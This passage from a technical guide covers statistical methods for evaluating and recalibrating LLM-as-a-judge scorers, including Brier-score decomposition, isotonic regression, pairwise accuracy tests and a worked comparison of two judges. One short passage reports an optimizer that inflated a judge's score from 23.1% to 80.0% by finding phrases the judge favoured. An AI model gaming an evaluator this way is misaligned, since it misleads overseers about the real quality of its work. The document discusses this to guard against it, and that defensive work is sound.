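The estimate of REL is therefore too high on average. The estimate of RES is usually too high as well, but *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) notes that it can also be too low. This happens when the judge separates good answers from bad ones almost perfectly, because fₖ(1 − fₖ) is then close to zero at every level.

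Ferro and Fricker show that no estimate can remove the bias completely, but they propose a correction that makes it smaller. If a level has nₖ labelled answers and gₖ of them are good, the correction is

c = (1/N) × Σ gₖ(nₖ − gₖ) / [nₖ(nₖ − 1)]

The sum leaves out levels with only one answer. The corrected REL is REL − c, and the corrected RES is RES − c + b(1 − b)/(N − 1), where b is the share of good answers in the sample.

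For Judge A's 100 answers, c is 0.0043, so REL falls from 0.040 to 0.036 and RES from 0.040 to 0.038. For Judge B, RES falls from 0.010 to 0.008, and REL falls from 0 to −0.005. A true REL cannot be negative, so a developer should read −0.005 as roughly zero.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on simulated forecasts with six score levels and 250 outcomes. The uncorrected estimates of REL and RES were both about 0.003 too high on average. After correction, the average error was about 0.001 for REL and less than 0.001 for RES. But a single estimate of RES still typically missed the true value of 0.029 by 0.008 or 0.009. With errors that large, one could usually detect a fall in RES from 0.04 to 0.01, but not from 0.04 to 0.03.

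### CORP and isotonic regression

If a judge outputs probabilities such as 0.7312, the estimates also depend on how the developer groups those probabilities. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the calibration of a set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups, and the three plots looked very different.

Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression to choose the groups. It assumes that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of a good answer, and it merges scores that break this rule:

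1. Sort the answers by score and calculate the share of good answers at each score.
2. Starting from the lowest score, look for a share that is lower than the one before it.
3. Merge those two groups and calculate their combined share.
4. If the combined share is lower than the share before it, merge again.
5. Continue until the shares never fall as the score rises.

Here is an example with ten labelled answers at each score:

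| Judge's score | Good answers | Share before merging | Share after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

The share of good answers is lower at 0.7 than at 0.5, so the method merges them into a group with 40% good answers. That is lower than the 50% at 0.4, so it merges all three into one group, where 13 of the 30 answers are good.

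The merged shares serve as recalibrated scores. CORP's miscalibration term, MCB, is the judge's Brier score minus the Brier score of the merged shares. Its discrimination term, DSC, is the Brier score of a constant base rate minus the Brier score of the merged shares. In the example, MCB is 0.037 and DSC is 0.052, while REL is 0.054 and RES is 0.070. MCB never exceeds REL, and DSC never exceeds RES, because merging groups never lowers the Brier score of the recalibrated scores. The terms in each pair are equal if the shares already rise with the score, as they do for Judges A and B.

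DSC has two advantages over RES. It is zero for the reversed judge, because isotonic regression merges all of that judge's scores into one group. It also picks up less noise. For the judge with ten random scores, the average estimate of discrimination is 0.011 with RES and about 0.002 with DSC.

The Niamey forecasts include a real case that resembles Judges A and B. The forecast from a leading weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, with an MCB of 0.066 and a DSC of 0.044. A statistically adjusted version had a better Brier score of 0.232 and a lower MCB of 0.018, but its DSC was also lower, at 0.030. With only 86 days of forecasts, the loss of discrimination could be due to chance.

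Recalibrated scores can still look too good when a developer fits isotonic regression to the same labels used to calculate MCB and DSC, as *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns. Both terms then come out too high. In an example in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), this bias raised one estimate of miscalibration from a true value of 1.23 to 1.26. Using new data or cross-validation, which fits the regression on one part of the data and tests it on another, reduces the bias.

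*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) recalibrates with a straight line instead, because it is less likely to fit noise. The paper also introduces a test of whether two forecasters differ in discrimination. In its application to US inflation forecasts, professional forecasters discriminated significantly better than consumers, although the difference in overall error was usually not significant. A developer who compares two judges only on overall error could miss a similar difference in discrimination.

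DSC still pools answers to different prompts, so the prompt-only judge does well on it. The decision to accept a new judge should depend on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### Comparing the old and new judges

The old and new judges should score the same pairs of answers, because some pairs are hard for any judge and one judge could otherwise get more of them by chance. For each pair, the developer gives each judge 1 point for preferring the better answer, half a point for a tie and 0 for preferring the worse one. The developer then averages the difference between the judges' points over all pairs.

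To find the margin of error, the developer can resample whole prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original, allowing repeats.
2. For each prompt drawn, include all of its answers, labels and scores from both judges.
3. Calculate the difference between the judges.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

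Resampling single answers would make the result look too precise, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If half of the variation in quality lies between prompts, labelling four answers to each of 100 prompts measures average quality about as precisely as labelling 160 unrelated answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also resamples whole questions, cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also compares two samples from one model to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. Running the old judge twice would measure this for the judge.

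*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the sample size that such comparisons need, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates a similar calculation. A rough version for pairs is

number of pairs = 7.84 × s² / d²

where d is the loss the developer wants to detect and s² is the variance of the difference in points between the judges. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level.

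Suppose Judge B is Judge A with a random quarter of its scores switched. Then s² is 0.12, and detecting the fall from 70% to 60% takes about 95 pairs if both judges score the same pairs, or about 177 pairs per judge if they score different ones. Detecting a 5-point loss takes about 380 pairs, even when both judges score the same ones.

Each pair must contain a better and a worse answer. In the earlier test set of easy and hard prompts, only 18% of random pairs did, so finding 95 such pairs would take more than 500 prompts. Prompts of medium difficulty produce them more efficiently.

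Running both judges before collecting labels also reduces the labeling work. If they make the same choice on a pair, or both tie, its label cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. In this example, people would need to label only about 40% of the pairs. Those labels would show which judge is better, but not how accurate either one is.

### Choose for order, then recalibrate

The main remedy uses three sets of labelled prompts. The optimizer uses one set to find the version of the judge that best orders answers to the same prompt. The developer then uses another set to recalibrate that version's scores and a third to decide whether to accept it. All answers to a prompt should go into the same set, so that what the optimizer learned about a prompt can't help the judge in the final test.

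The separate test set matters because an optimizer that tries many prompts will select partly for luck. If twenty new prompts are all as good as the old one, the highest-scoring one can easily score several points higher than the old one on 95 pairs.

This approach works because recalibration preserves nearly all of a judge's resolution but cannot restore resolution that an optimizer has removed. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) provides a theoretical basis by proving that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities from any model that ranks good and bad examples as well as possible.

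But that proof concerns rankings across all examples. A judge chosen only for how well it ranks answers to the same prompt can use a different scale for each prompt, as reward models can, and no single recalibration can correct all of these scales. If the judge will also serve as a pass/fail gate, the developer should choose the version with the lowest error after recalibration from among those that rank answers about equally well.

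There is some direct evidence that changing a judge's instructions can improve its choices between answers to the same prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested judges on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. Before collecting any data, they wrote a sentence for each type of task about what mattered in it, such as whether the reasoning in a maths answer was valid. Adding these sentences to the judge's instructions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%, at almost no extra cost.

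The share of ties also fell by 3 points, and the researchers counted every tie as wrong, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties. But the sentence still added 2.1 points when they averaged eight scores per answer, which left few ties. The gain was largest in maths, at 12 points, while accuracy on following precise instructions fell from 34.0% to 32.1%.

### What recalibration changes

In November 2026, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen) compared 17 recalibration methods using four judge models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. It held out 30% of the data for testing.

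The best-ranked method was quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score with the human rating at the same percentile. If a judge gives 60% of answers a 4 or lower, and 60% of human ratings are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. This method cut the median absolute error by about 31%, to 0.53 points. Fourteen of the 17 methods significantly improved on the raw scores.

Recalibration left the median Spearman correlation with human ratings at 0.494 and the median Kendall correlation at 0.450. Subasic and colleagues conclude that recalibration corrects the scale of the scores but not their order. These figures are medians over many methods and datasets, so the correlations for particular judges could still have changed. They also pool different prompts, so they don't directly show whether choices within a prompt changed.

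Quantile matching uses the distributions of judge scores and human ratings but not which rating belongs to which answer, so it can make even a random judge's scores look like human ratings. Isotonic regression, which uses each answer's human rating, cut the median error by 26% but made the distribution of scores less like the human one. This isn't a flaw, because a calibrated judge's scores normally vary less than human ratings. Isotonic regression is the better choice for developers who need scores that match average outcomes, even though it ranked lower in this comparison.

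A few hundred labels were usually enough. Methods that update as labels arrive had about the same error after 200 labels as after all of them. No method worked on the BiGGen Bench dataset, and the researchers suggest that its scoring criteria varied too much between tasks for one correction to work.

### How recalibration can damage the order

Recalibration made one judge worse in a study at the bank Wells Fargo. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which LLM judges will be reliable on a given text and combines their scores. In one experiment, they recalibrated each judge with isotonic regression before combining the scores. On summaries that people had rated for completeness, Gemini 2.5 Flash's Kendall correlation with those ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.54, as recalibration turned many of its 5s into 4s.

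The drop in Kendall's correlation probably occurred because answers that had scored 5 became tied with answers that already had a 4. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the new scores being too low, but lowering scores does not change Kendall's correlation unless it changes their order or creates ties. Rounding would create these ties. If answers with a 4 have an average human rating of 3.7 and those with a 5 have an average of 4.3, isotonic regression keeps them apart, but rounding turns both into a 4.

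Rounding would also explain a more extreme result in the same study. On one dataset that tested whether answers stuck to their sources, recalibration left five of the ten judges each giving every answer the same score. For one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation went from 0.32 to undefined.

The effect on the full system was small and mixed. Its correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for summary completeness and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for sticking to sources.

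In theory, isotonic regression without rounding should not lower the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the data used to fit it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the recalibrated ROC curve is the convex hull of the original, so it never lies below the original curve. On new data, merging different scores into one value can still hide real differences between answers. A best-of-n system can avoid this by choosing answers with the original scores and using the recalibrated ones only to decide whether the chosen answer is good enough.

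### A floor on discrimination

A developer who must optimize an error metric can add a rule that rejects any new version of the judge whose discrimination falls too far. This rule would have rejected the judge prompt that gave every codebase a score of 3. It requires extra labels for pairs of answers to the same prompt, and none of the optimization studies described above has tested it.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from language models, used a weaker check. The researchers chose the judge's instructions by their absolute error against doctors' ratings. They then reran the chosen instructions and compared them with the original instructions, no instructions, and a constant score equal to the median rating. Comparison with a constant can reveal that a judge has stopped distinguishing between answers, but not that it has lost only part of that ability.

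An accuracy floor can fail gradually if each revision is compared only with the one before it. If each revision may lose up to 2 percentage points, ten revisions could lose 20 points. The developer should therefore compare every revision with the original judge.

The optimizer should not be able to see or change the test. In another of Wahi's experiments, an optimizer raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding phrases the judge scored highly, although the work did not really improve. An optimizer that can reuse the test pairs could learn to pass the floor in the same way.

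### Training or selecting for rank

A developer can make the order of answers the optimizer's target instead of adding a floor. *SPLICE* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrites a judge's rubric to raise its Spearman correlation with human ratings. The original rubric had an average correlation of 0.555 across six judge models. For comparison, the researchers also tried a simpler method, sampling many new prompts and keeping the best, which lowered the correlation by 0.049 on average across five settings. Optimizing for a better target can still make a judge worse, so the final test should include the original prompt.

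For training weights, one option is the margin-ranking loss, which Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, used as an extra objective when training a system that combines several judges:

loss = max(0, m − (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer))

The loss is zero once the better answer is ahead by at least the margin, m. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the loss, but the size of the difference between them does, and a poorly chosen margin can bring back the original problem. On pairs of one good and one bad answer, with a margin of 0.2, Judge B has a lower average loss than Judge A (0.160 against 0.174) because Judge A's mistakes are larger. With a margin of 0.5, Judge A has the lower loss (0.327 against 0.460). Developers can train with this loss, but they should choose between trained judges by pairwise accuracy or recovery.

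A ranking target needs labelled comparisons within prompts, and the resulting scores usually need recalibration before anyone can use them as probabilities.

### Harder pairs in the development set

An optimizer learns little about fine distinctions from pairs in which one answer is obviously terrible. Landesberg's results changed a lot when the test included deliberately unhelpful answers. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with answers that people had rated on a three-level scale. Their judges could tell top-rated answers from bottom-rated ones more easily than from middle-rated ones, and they did worse on long answers, many of which had the middle rating.

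These results show that easy pairs inflate a judge's measured ability. The idea that optimizing on difficult pairs produces a better judge is reasonable but untested.

Difficult pairs also have noisier labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a judge with 70% accuracy appears to have only 58%, and one with 60% accuracy appears to have 54%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes roughly six times as many pairs. Pairs that are too close may leave the optimizer with little but noise to learn from. A few pairs with obvious errors should stay in the set, so that a new version cannot get better at fine distinctions by ignoring serious mistakes.

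### Averaging the judge's possible scores

Of these additional remedies, soft scoring has the best evidence. It uses the average of a judge's possible ratings instead of the most likely one. Liu and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of datasets and judge models, with rating scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. In most runs, soft scores had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than the most likely ratings did.

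Each of the five scales was best in at least one combination, so a developer can't rely on a finer scale alone to preserve discrimination.

Soft scoring needs no extra model calls, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer. It also helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring.

The alternative is to run the judge several times and average the scores. Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came from the first three scores.

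Much of this gain may depend on how the researchers counted ties. If most ties were between the correct answer and one other, breaking them at random would have given about 82% accuracy with one score and 84% with eight, so a best-of-n system could improve by only about 2 points. In Landesberg's data, too, averaging removed most ties but improved accuracy only a little.

Averaging cannot correct a consistent preference for the wrong answer. Lail and Markham also showed the judge an already scored example to make its use of the scale more consistent. This added 1 to 2 points when the judge gave one score but nothing when it gave eight, so the example may have helped mainly by reducing noise.

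### Comparing answers directly

Pairwise judging doesn't need a shared scale, and it can show differences that separate scores miss. It worked well for choosing translations, but separate scores did better in Landesberg's stricter test on chat answers.

The number of comparisons needed to judge every pair of candidates rises quickly, from six with four candidates to 120 with 16. Judges can favour whichever answer they read first, so a careful developer runs each comparison in both orders, which doubles the total for 16 candidates to 240 calls. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) runs each comparison in both orders with three different rubrics.

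Pairwise preferences can also be inconsistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a vote among the three produces no winner. Pairwise judging also doesn't measure whether the winner is good enough to publish, so a pass/fail gate would still need a separate score.

### A test that rejects Judge B

Suppose a developer has optimized Judge A for its Brier score and now wants to know whether to replace it with Judge B. The developer collects 300 new prompts, each with one good and one bad answer, and decides on two rules before looking at the results:

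- The new judge's pairwise accuracy must not be more than 5 percentage points below the old judge's. To allow for chance, the developer resamples the prompts 2,000 times and requires the difference to be above −5 points in at least 95% of the samples.
- The new judge must have a lower Brier score than the old judge after the developer has recalibrated both on 200 separate labels.

The table shows the expected results, again assuming that Judge B is Judge A with a quarter of its scores randomly switched.

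| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Prefers the good answer | 147 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Ties | 126 pairs | 144 pairs |
| Prefers the bad answer | 27 pairs | 48 pairs |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties count half | 70% | 60% |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.212 | 0.242 |

Judge B fails both rules. Its accuracy is 10 points lower than Judge A's, with a standard error of 2 points, so about 95% of the resampled differences lie above −13.3. To pass, that figure would have to be above −5. Judge B's Brier score is also no longer better once the developer recalibrates Judge A.

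A new judge with the same discrimination as Judge A would still pass the accuracy rule about 80% of the time if its choices differed from Judge A's about as often as Judge B's do. With 100 pairs, it would pass less than half the time, so a developer with fewer labels would have to accept a lower floor or reject more good revisions.

The developer therefore keeps Judge A and recalibrates its scores.
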